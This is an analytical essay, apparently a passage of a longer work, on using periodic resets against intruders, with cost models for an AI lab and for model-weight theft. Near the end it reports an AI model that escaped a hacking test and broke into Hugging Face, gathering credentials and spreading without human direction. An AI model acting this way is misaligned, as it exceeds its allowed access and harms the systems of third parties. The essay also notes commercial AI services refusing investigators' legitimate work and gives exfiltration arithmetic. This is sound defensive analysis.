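A permanent copy does less damage if the information soon goes out of date. Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues (2019), in *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, let the value of control, and the cost of moves, shrink by a constant percentage per unit of time. The two players may discount the future at different rates. If r is the intruder's discount rate, controlling the resource forever is worth only

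1/r

in units of control at today's value. If the value halves every year, for instance, permanent control is worth 527 days at today's value. If it halves every 30 days, permanent control is worth 43 days.

An intruder whose move cost is at least 1/r therefore stays away, even if the defender never resets anything. This cannot happen in the original game, where permanent control has unlimited value, so any undefended system is worth attacking. Merlevede and colleagues consider this an essential improvement, because in practice most attackers leave most systems alone.

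Discounting also favors the defender, who starts the game in control while the resource is most valuable. The defender has less reason to reset as time goes on. The intruder has a reason to hurry, but each attack costs money now and brings gains later, so a higher discount rate can make the intruder attack either more or less often.

The game can have up to three equilibria. In one example, both players move at exponentially distributed intervals. The defender gives up the equivalent of 0.16 months of control for each reset, and the intruder gives up the equivalent of 0.75 months for each attack (the paper's time units are abstract, so months are for illustration). The defender values control next month at 42% of control this month, while the intruder's valuation falls by 0.5% a month.

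| Defender resets every | Intruder attacks every | Defender's benefit | Intruder's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 13 months | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 28 months | 5.2 months | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 4.3 months | 3.1 months | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Both players do best when the defender never resets. The intruder arrives after 13 months on average and stays permanently, but by then the defender has received nearly all the value it cares about. Never resetting would be reasonable for a company guarding next quarter's earnings figures, but a mistake for one that underestimates how long its secrets matter. Merlevede and colleagues warn that neglecting long-term consequences can seem to justify inadequate security, and they give cyberespionage as an example.

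If a resource loses value over time, resetting it at a constant rate forever is wasteful. In *Time-Dependent Strategies in Games of Timing*, Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues space the moves so that the resource produces equal value between consecutive moves. Suppose the value halves every year and the defender wants a quarter of the total value to fall between resets. If the first reset comes on day 70, the next three come on about days 247, 516 and 1,095. The defender then stops, because only an eighth of the value is left. Merlevede and colleagues suggest this approach could also suit a key or token with a fixed expiry date, which loses value as the date approaches even though resetting it costs as much as before.

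These results depend on how quickly the value falls. If it halves in the first three years, takes another twelve to halve again, and keeps slowing in this way, the total future value is unlimited. Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, find that FlipIt's original results still hold in such cases, and that starting in control gives the defender no advantage. They regard this slow discounting as the kind researchers observe most often.

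Discounting makes old secrets worth less, but the players' payoffs still depend on how long they are in control. An intruder that copied a file on the first day stops receiving a payoff at the next reset, as in FlipIt, even though it still has the file.

### A race to copy a file

An example with invented figures shows what changes when an intruder keeps the data it copies. The intruder needs a total of 100 days of access to copy a large file. It starts outside the system and takes 10 days on average to get in, both initially and after each reset. It keeps every piece it has copied, so it can continue where it left off.

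Without resets, the theft takes 110 days. If getting in always takes 10 days, monthly resets leave the intruder 20 days of access in every 30, and the theft finishes on day 150, after five entries. Weekly resets prevent the theft, because each one comes before the intruder gets in.

Weekly resets are less effective if the time to get in varies. If it is exponentially distributed, the average access in a cycle of d days is

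d − 10(1 − e^(−d/10))

where the part after the minus sign is the average time the intruder spends outside. For monthly resets, this comes to 20.5 days per cycle, so the intruder needs about 4.9 cycles, or 146 days. For weekly resets, it is just under 2 days per cycle, and the theft takes about a year.

| Resets | Time to copy the file if re-entry takes exactly 10 days | Approximate time if re-entry time varies |
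|---|---|---|
| None | 110 days | 110 days |
| Every 60 days | 120 days | 120 days |
| Every 30 days | 150 days | 146 days |
| Every 14 days | 350 days | 217 days |
| Every 7 days | Never finishes | 356 days |
| Every day | Never finishes | 5.7 years |

Monthly resets delay the theft by only about five weeks. Resets start to matter when the interval is close to the time the intruder needs to get back in. In the last column, no interval stops the theft altogether, because the intruder sometimes gets in quickly. With weekly resets, it gets in before the next reset about half the time and then has nearly 4 days of access on average.

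All of these times assume that each reset removes the intruder completely. An intruder with a foothold on another machine can return within minutes of each reset, and the theft then takes about 110 days however often the defender resets.

Resets also make the theft more expensive. With weekly resets, the intruder has to break in about 26 times instead of once. If each break-in costs $1 million and the file is worth $20 million to the intruder, the theft loses about $6 million instead of making $19 million. Monthly resets would not deter this intruder, because five break-ins cost only $5 million.

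This kind of deterrence weakens as the intruder copies more of the file. Suppose the intruder already has a quarter of the file when the defender switches to weekly resets. It needs about 19 more break-ins, at a cost of $19 million, to get a file worth $20 million. The money it has already spent is gone either way, so it does better to continue. A defender who waits for signs of theft before speeding up the resets may therefore act too late to make the intruder give up. FlipIt has no such effect, because an intruder's past moves don't make later ones more valuable.

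Each break-in also gives the defender another chance to detect the intruder. If the chance of detection is 5% per break-in, the intruder has a 77% chance of remaining undetected after five break-ins, but a 26% chance after 26 break-ins.

The defender would do much better if partial copies were useless. The intruder would then need 100 uninterrupted days, and even resets every 90 days would prevent the theft. Herzberg and colleagues' renewable shares have this property, but it is harder to achieve for a large file that programs use constantly, because a complete, readable version has to exist somewhere.

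If the intruder can copy the file in an hour, a single entry is enough to steal it. When the time to get in is exponentially distributed, the intruder has the file after about 10 days on average, whether the defender resets monthly, weekly or not at all. An intruder who has been trying for a week is no closer to getting in than one who has just started, so a reset destroys no progress. When getting in always takes exactly 10 days, weekly resets still keep the intruder out, but monthly ones don't protect the file. Resets also can't help if the intruder was inside before they began, because the file has already been copied.

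### Copying the weights of an AI model

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the weights of the most advanced models result from investments of hundreds of millions of dollars and that a thief could easily use them. But the files take up terabytes, so they are harder to move out of a data center unnoticed than a secret someone could memorize.

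Copying time depends on the speed of the connection as well as the size of the files, so even a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, is not necessarily slow to copy.

| Speed available to the thief | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years |

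At ordinary data center speeds, copying a terabyte of weights would take closer to an hour than to 100 days. To make the theft last 100 days, the lab would have to limit the thief to about 10 gigabytes a day. Resets and limits on outgoing data therefore work best together. A strict limit slows the copying enough for resets to interrupt it. Without one, even weekly resets may come too late.

A lab cannot cut off outgoing data completely if customers use its model over the internet. Suppose it sends them 50 gigabytes of text a day. A thief who hid 10 gigabytes of weights a day in that traffic would increase it by a fifth, which somebody might notice. Taking 1 gigabyte a day would add only 2%, but copying a terabyte would then take 1,000 days. Weekly resets, with the re-entry times used above, would extend that to almost ten years.

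The limit also has to cover every route by which data can leave. IAPS lists three: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, and covert channels. The lab has to limit the total rate across these routes, because two channels with the same limit would let the thief copy data twice as fast as one channel would.

A thief may also be able to shrink the file by storing each weight with fewer digits, usually with some loss of quality in the model. If this reduced the file to a quarter of its size, the 100 days of copying would fall to 25. With monthly resets and exactly 10 days to get in after each one, the theft would then end on day 45 instead of day 150. A lab should therefore base its limit on the size of the smallest version a thief would want.

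Limits on outgoing data do little to protect a lab's secrets other than model weights. IAPS contrasts weights with algorithms and ideas, which a person can remember and pass on in conversation. A description of a new training method may fit in a few pages, which an intruder can copy in seconds, so the defender has to keep the intruder from ever reaching it.

### When a delay is worth having

Delaying a theft helps if the file will be worth less to the thief by the time the copy is complete. A stolen AI model may lose much of its value once the thief can get a better one by other means, such as by downloading a model that another developer has published. The benefit of resets then depends on how quickly this happens. If the file takes 100 days of access to copy and re-entry times vary, the thief ends up with the following:

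| Resets | Copy complete | Value left if it halves every six months | Value left if it halves every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 110 | 66% | 90% |
| Monthly | Day 146 | 57% | 87% |
| Weekly | Day 356 | 26% | 71% |

Monthly resets reduce the thief's gain by less than a tenth of the file's original value, whether the model ages quickly or slowly. Weekly resets reduce it by 40 percentage points if the model ages quickly, but by only about 19 if it ages slowly.

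A lab can also set a deadline for the thief by deleting the old weights when it replaces a model. Suppose it replaces the model after 180 days. Monthly resets don't help, since the thief usually finishes a month before the deadline. With weekly resets, the thief has only about 51 days of access in that time and gets about half the file, which would probably be of little use. To keep the average thief from finishing in time, the lab would have to reset at least every 19 days, and more often to stop a lucky thief. It would also have to delete every backup, because a thief could continue with any identical copy.

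Defenders would be unwise to count on the thief losing patience. IAPS points out that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed in critical US networks undetected for months or years. Such an intruder could wait a year for a file that would still be useful by then.

Delay is worth much less if the main concern is the harm a thief could do with the model. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers does not become less capable when its developer releases a better one, although the hospital may have improved its defenses by then. The lab may no longer earn anything from the old model and see little reason to keep paying for resets. In Merlevede and colleagues' example, an impatient defender does best by never resetting, but the defender's benefit doesn't include harm to other people. IAPS makes a similar point about AI data centers, whose private owners are likely to spend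 too little on security because they don't bear all the harm a breach does to society.

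## What evicting an intruder would cost an AI lab

AI labs train and run their models on clusters, data centers full of specialized chips called accelerators. Taking a cluster out of service to clean it leaves hardware that costs millions of dollars a day idle, whether or not an intruder was there. A lab would also have to replace its employees' logins, the credentials its programs use and much else, because an intruder who keeps access through any of these can return.

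None of the models described so far takes its costs from an AI lab's records, so this section uses a hypothetical lab with 3,000 employees, whose time costs $150 an hour each, and 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers. Each accelerator costs $2 an hour, whether or not it is in use.

### Five things to reset

| What the lab resets | Work involved | Cost | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff identities | Two hours per employee for a new password, a new login device and a clean laptop | $0.9 million | Confirming that each person is who they claim to be |
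| Service credentials | One hour for each of 5,000 credentials, mostly spent finding the programs that use it | $0.75 million | Programs that fail because they still expect the old credential |
| Build systems | Reinstalling the servers that turn source code into working software, while 1,000 engineers wait for two days | $2.4 million | No new software until the work is finished |
| Cluster hosts and firmware | Reinstalling every server while the whole cluster is off for a day | $4.8 million | Training stops |
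| Suppliers' access | 20 hours for each of 50 suppliers | $0.15 million | Waiting for suppliers to clean their own systems |

Together these resets cost $9 million. The number of service credentials is about what Cloudflare rotated after its 2023 intrusion, but the hours are guesses.

The lab has to clean the build systems before it rebuilds the cluster. Otherwise, an intruder on a build server could add a program to the software that the lab installs on rebuilt machines, and the $4.8 million rebuild would spread that program across the cluster.

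The costs for suppliers look low in the table because the lab pays only for its own part of the work. It can cut a supplier's connection in minutes, but it can't rebuild the supplier's machines, so an intruder who is still on them may come back as soon as the connection is restored.

Disconnecting from the internet for several days, as in CISA's SolarWinds guidance, could cost more than everything in the table. A lab that earned $10 million a day from online customers would lose $30 million in three days, unless it could keep serving them from a separate network.

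### Shutting down or rebuilding in turn

Leaving 100,000 accelerators idle for a day at $2 an hour each costs $4.8 million. Doing this one day in every five costs about $350 million a year and stretches a 100-day training run to 125 days. The $2 rate may understate the cost to a lab in a close race, which might pay far more to avoid losing those 25 days.

A rolling rebuild is much cheaper. If each server is out of service for two hours every 5 days, fewer than 2% of the accelerators are idle at any moment. This works well for servers that answer customers' questions, because other servers can take over their work. It is harder for a large training run, in which thousands of accelerators work on one calculation and may all have to stop when one drops out.

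Training software already has to handle such interruptions. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Labs therefore save copies of a run as it proceeds, and some software can redo only the work lost when a server fails. A lab could use the same methods to take healthy servers out of a run and rebuild them.

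Rebuilding every server once every 5 days means rebuilding about 100 an hour, so removing them one at a time would be too disruptive. Suppose instead that the lab swaps about 200 servers for freshly rebuilt ones every two hours, pausing the run for 5 minutes each time.

| Method, repeated every 5 days | Capacity lost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster off for a day | 20% | $350 million |
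| Rolling rebuild, no pauses | 1.7% | $29 million |
| Rolling rebuild, with pauses for a training run | 5.8% | $102 million |

The shutdown's advantage is that it leaves no infected servers running to reinfect the clean ones. A full shutdown every three months, perhaps between training runs, would add only $19 million a year to the cost of rolling rebuilds. An intruder who survived by moving from server to server could then stay for at most three months, if the shutdown removed every foothold.

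Intruders are difficult to evict from firmware, the software that is built into a computer's components and runs beneath the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an intruder's program in firmware can survive a reinstallation of the operating system and even a new disk. One hiding place is the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart, monitor and update a server remotely, even when its operating system isn't working.

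The one-day shutdown assumes that the lab can rewrite firmware remotely, but remote updates may go through the controller that the intruder has taken over. If technicians instead had to spend half an hour on each server, the work would take 6,250 hours. The labor would cost only about $940,000, but a team of 50 would need 16 working days. Even if the team worked through weekends, keeping the cluster off for those 16 days would cost $77 million in idle accelerators.

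### Credentials that expire within the hour

Credentials are the easiest item on the list to reset cheaply. If a program's credential expires after an hour and a central service issues the next one automatically, the lab pays to build and run that service, but each further reset costs almost nothing. A thief who copies a credential at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average.

Automatic expiry also protects against credentials that defenders forget to revoke. If the four credentials that Cloudflare overlooked had expired after an hour, they would have stopped working long before the intruder tried them.

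SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials as a lesson from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Once the intruder could run programs on the company's machines, it relied heavily on exposed service credentials.

Short-lived credentials don't evict an intruder who controls a server, because the server receives a fresh credential every hour and the intruder can copy each one. The lab still has to rebuild the server. It also has to protect the service that issues credentials, since an intruder there could create them at will.

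### What the intruder would pay to return

A lab that wants to deter an intruder has to know both what resets cost and what it would cost the intruder to get back in.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five categories by the resources and skill behind an operation. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each should withstand attackers in the matching category. RAND also listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons.

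The SL5 Task Force has since begun to turn the highest level into a technical standard. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. That budget covers an entire operation, and getting back in after one reset is a small part of it. If re-entry took one hundredth of the $1 billion, it would cost $10 million, but that fraction is a guess.

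If a day's access is worth $2 million to the intruder, a $10 million re-entry cost equals 5 days of access, so the move cost k1 is 5 days. The drop-out interval is therefore 5 days for an observing intruder and 10 days for a blind one.

The true cost of getting back in may be much lower. RAND points out that state attackers build tools and infrastructure once and reuse them, so another attack costs them far less than the first. If getting back in cost $500,000, the interval for an observing intruder would fall from 5 days to 6 hours.

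Which figure applies depends partly on what the lab does during the reset. An intruder can reuse the same method if the lab rebuilds the server with the same flaw, but has to find another flaw if the lab finds and closes the first. Investigating how an intruder got in can therefore be worth more than many resets. In this example, closing the flaw would raise the re-entry cost by a factor of 20 and let the lab reset one twentieth as often.

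Frequent resets could also exhaust an intruder's budget. An intruder who had to return every 5 days at $10 million a time would spend $730 million a year. RAND cites a claim that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million on all its cyber operations, so even a government might hesitate. A $1 billion budget would last for 100 returns, or 500 days. At $500,000 a return, however, the intruder would spend only about $37 million a year.

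### When access is worth too much

The interval shrinks as the lab's systems become more valuable to the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab that is close to automating AI research and that governments would have strong reasons to spy on or disrupt. If access were worth $100 million a day to an intruder and re-entry cost $10 million, the interval would be only a few hours.

| Value of a day's access to the intruder | Longest interval, observing intruder | Longest interval, blind intruder | Yearly cost of keeping an observing intruder out, one-day shutdowns | The same, with resets at $10,000 each |
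|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 20 days | 40 days | $88 million | $0.2 million |
| $2 million | 5 days | 10 days | $350 million | $0.7 million |
| $100 million | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | Impossible | $37 million |

In the last row, the lab would have to fit ten one-day shutdowns into every day. FlipIt's formulas don't account for this problem, because a reset in FlipIt takes no time. Suppose a day of control is worth $100 million to both sides and a reset costs $4.8 million. The ratio of the move costs is then 0.48, so the formulas give the defender a benefit of 0.52 from driving the intruder out. As with the e-mail account, the value of control cancels out of the ratio, so the result is the same at $2 million a day.

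In money, the defender's daily spending is

cost of a reset × value of a day's access to the intruder / re-entry cost

The spending grows in proportion to what the intruder stands to gain, which the lab doesn't control. If that gain is $100 million a day, each reset must cost less than $100,000 to keep the spending below $1 million a day. For the invented lab, that is about 1% of the cost of a full campaign.

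A lab in this position can't rely on making the intruder give up. It can still use resets to interrupt a slow theft, for example when a strict limit on outgoing data makes copying a model's weights take months. It can also make re-entry harder. Raising the re-entry cost from $10 million to $100 million would lengthen the interval between resets from 2.4 hours to a day, which is barely long enough for rolling rebuilds and far too short for full shutdowns.

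### Research secrets that keep arriving

Whether each day of access has value depends on what the intruder wants. FlipIt fits ongoing access to a lab's research better than a one-time theft of weights, because researchers produce new ideas every week and an evicted intruder misses the next ones.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, an intruder who lost access to all new methods would need about 30% more computing power than the lab after three months, and twice as much after eight.

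The real gap would be smaller because the eight-month figure covers progress across the whole field, much of it published, and an evicted intruder can still read the papers.

An intruder can also steal the research a lab has already done. Suppose that this backlog is worth $500 million to the intruder and the lab's new work is worth $2 million a day. The first successful break-in brings in the $500 million, so no reset schedule the lab could afford would discourage it. Resets every 5 days would only make it unprofitable to return for the new work.

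Even that is too optimistic if the lab keeps its notes where the intruder can find them. An intruder who returns for one afternoon after three months away can copy everything written in the meantime. The absence only delays the theft, and the intruder can save money by visiting a few times a year. If a visit every three months costs $10 million and brings back $180 million of new work, it is well worth the money. FlipIt excludes this case by assuming that a player earns nothing for the time it is not in control.

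Resets protect research better if no single break-in reaches much of it. The main principle of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that each person and system has only a part. If the lab divided its new research equally among ten compartments, each requiring a separate $10 million break-in, the intruder would gain $200,000 a day from each. The reset interval that deters an observing intruder from returning to a compartment for live access would lengthen from 5 days to 50. However, researchers would no longer see most of their colleagues' work.

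A reset can't erase what people remember, and it doesn't lock out an employee who passes on secrets, because that employee gets a new password along with everyone else. The experts that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated recruiting or exploiting a lab's own people as highly feasible for every category of attacker, from amateurs to states.

### What the security standards cover

The SL5 draft would change the costs for both the lab and the intruder, and its measures would raise the cost of re-entry. It would isolate a lab's research network from the internet and keep the weights in enclaves, which are more isolated parts of that network. Only approved software with a valid digital signature could run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data would slow any theft.

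Some of the same measures make resets easier to check. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators in the enclaves to prove cryptographically which firmware they are running. After a rebuild, a lab could use this proof to find servers whose firmware had changed, without trusting the servers' own reports. The proof wouldn't reveal an intruder exploiting a flaw in the approved firmware.

Other measures would slow resets. Two people with the highest clearance must be present in the areas that house the protected network, and anyone without that clearance needs an escort. If technicians had to work on the firmware by hand, the two-person requirement would turn 6,250 hours of work into at least 12,500 person-hours.

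The draft doesn't specify how often a lab should rebuild its machines. Its controls follow the categories of an existing NIST catalog, but it has no section on incident response or contingency planning, where a reader would expect rules for recovery. Its section on identification and authentication covers how accelerators identify themselves but doesn't set a lifetime for credentials. These gaps are partly deliberate, because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and influencing chip designs. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to add most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

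According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5. The Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for the narrower purpose of running trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Because the software is fixed, every machine has a known correct state to return to, which should make a rebuild simple. RAND acknowledges that fixed software and limited connections restrict where such a facility is useful, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A research cluster couldn't work this way because its staff run new code every day.

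Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers ordinary AI data centers and comes closest to addressing eviction in its warnings about firmware attacks. It recommends countering them with hardware that checks software before running it. But its section on recovery deals with broken chips, failed disks and software faults. A server that restarts after a fault and rejoins a training run would count as recovered, even if an intruder's program remained in its firmware. The draft sets no credential lifetimes or intervals for rebuilding servers.

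NIST's advice is voluntary, and the public comment period on the draft ended on September 25, 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that the final version may be included in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. NIST has not written a rule on rebuilding, but such a rule would carry more weight than advice if contracts included it.

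### The clean-up at Hugging Face

The best public evidence of what an AI company does to evict an intruder comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test of its hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems, with no human directing it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads. From there the intruder collected credentials and spread to several clusters over a weekend.

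Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised servers, and replaced the credentials it knew were affected. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace their own access tokens.

Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on a Cloud Security Alliance report, says that staff rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. OpenAI's agents had left code from the hacking test all over the company's systems, and staff struggled to tell it apart from real malware, so they rebuilt any machine they were unsure about.

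That was a sensible rule, because rebuilding one more machine costs little. At the invented lab, taking a server with eight accelerators out of service for two hours costs $32. If leaving one infected server could force the lab to repeat a $9 million campaign, a rebuild is worthwhile even when the chance of infection is 1 in 280,000. The lab should examine a server before rebuilding it only if the examination is almost free or the lab needs the evidence.

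The rule is practical only for a company that has clean copies ready and can install them quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits the recovery partly to replacing credentials in bulk and to immutable infrastructure, in which staff never modify a server but replace it with a new one. In *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance*, the Alliance advises other companies to test within a month how fast they can recover from clean copies.

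There is some evidence that Hugging Face's credential resets were thorough. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that when OpenAI finished its own investigation and contacted Hugging Face to have credentials revoked, Hugging Face had already revoked them. One case isn't enough to show that Hugging Face found everything.

Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for labor, lost computing time or delay, so it can't replace the guesses in the $9 million estimate. The company is also an imperfect proxy for a lab that trains the largest models, because much of what it hosts is public and it may lose less by taking machines out of service.

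The attack also raises a doubt about deterrence, which works only if someone compares the cost of returning with the gain. Nobody at OpenAI had decided that breaking into Hugging Face was worth the money, so a higher re-entry cost might not have led anyone to call it off. Against a runaway AI system, a defender has to rely on resets that make the attack fail, or on its operator noticing and stopping it.

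### How AI changes the price of a move

The intruder at Hugging Face worked at a pace that a human team would struggle to match. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. The attack also passed through other organizations' systems before reaching Hugging Face, and a human team would have had to work through those systems one by one.

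Hugging Face concluded that such tools lower the cost of long, multi-stage attacks. The saving should be greatest for re-entry, because an AI system that has found a route into a network can reuse it after every reset for little more than the cost of computing, as long as the route stays open.

AI also sped up the defense. Hugging Face first noticed the attack through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It then had AI agents read the full record of the intruder's actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. This work nearly stalled at the start because commercial AI services refused to process the malicious code. Their safety rules had no way of distinguishing an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

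Faster investigation shortens the intruder's stay and helps the company find the flaw it has to fix. If automated detection also stopped half of the intruder's attempts to return, the intruder would need two attempts on average for each success, which would double its re-entry cost.

But a better investigator doesn't speed up every part of a reset. Suppose AI reduces the intruder's re-entry cost from $10 million to $1 million, and access to the lab is still worth $2 million a day. To keep an observing intruder out, the lab would have to reset every 12 hours instead of every 5 days, or 730 times a year.

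| Cost at one reset every 12 hours | With today's assumed effort | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Labor and waiting, per year | $3.1 billion ($4.2 million per reset) | $31 million ($42,000 per reset) |
| Idle accelerators, per year | $292 million (each server out for 2 hours) | $24 million (each server out for 10 minutes) |

To keep up with an intruder whose costs had fallen by a factor of ten, the lab would have to cut its labor by a factor of 100 and its rebuild time by a factor of 12. Even then it would spend $55 million a year, not counting any pauses in training. Some of these savings look achievable, since computers can already issue credentials and reinstall servers without help. Others depend on work that software can't speed up, such as a supplier cleaning its own network or a technician opening a server to replace its firmware.
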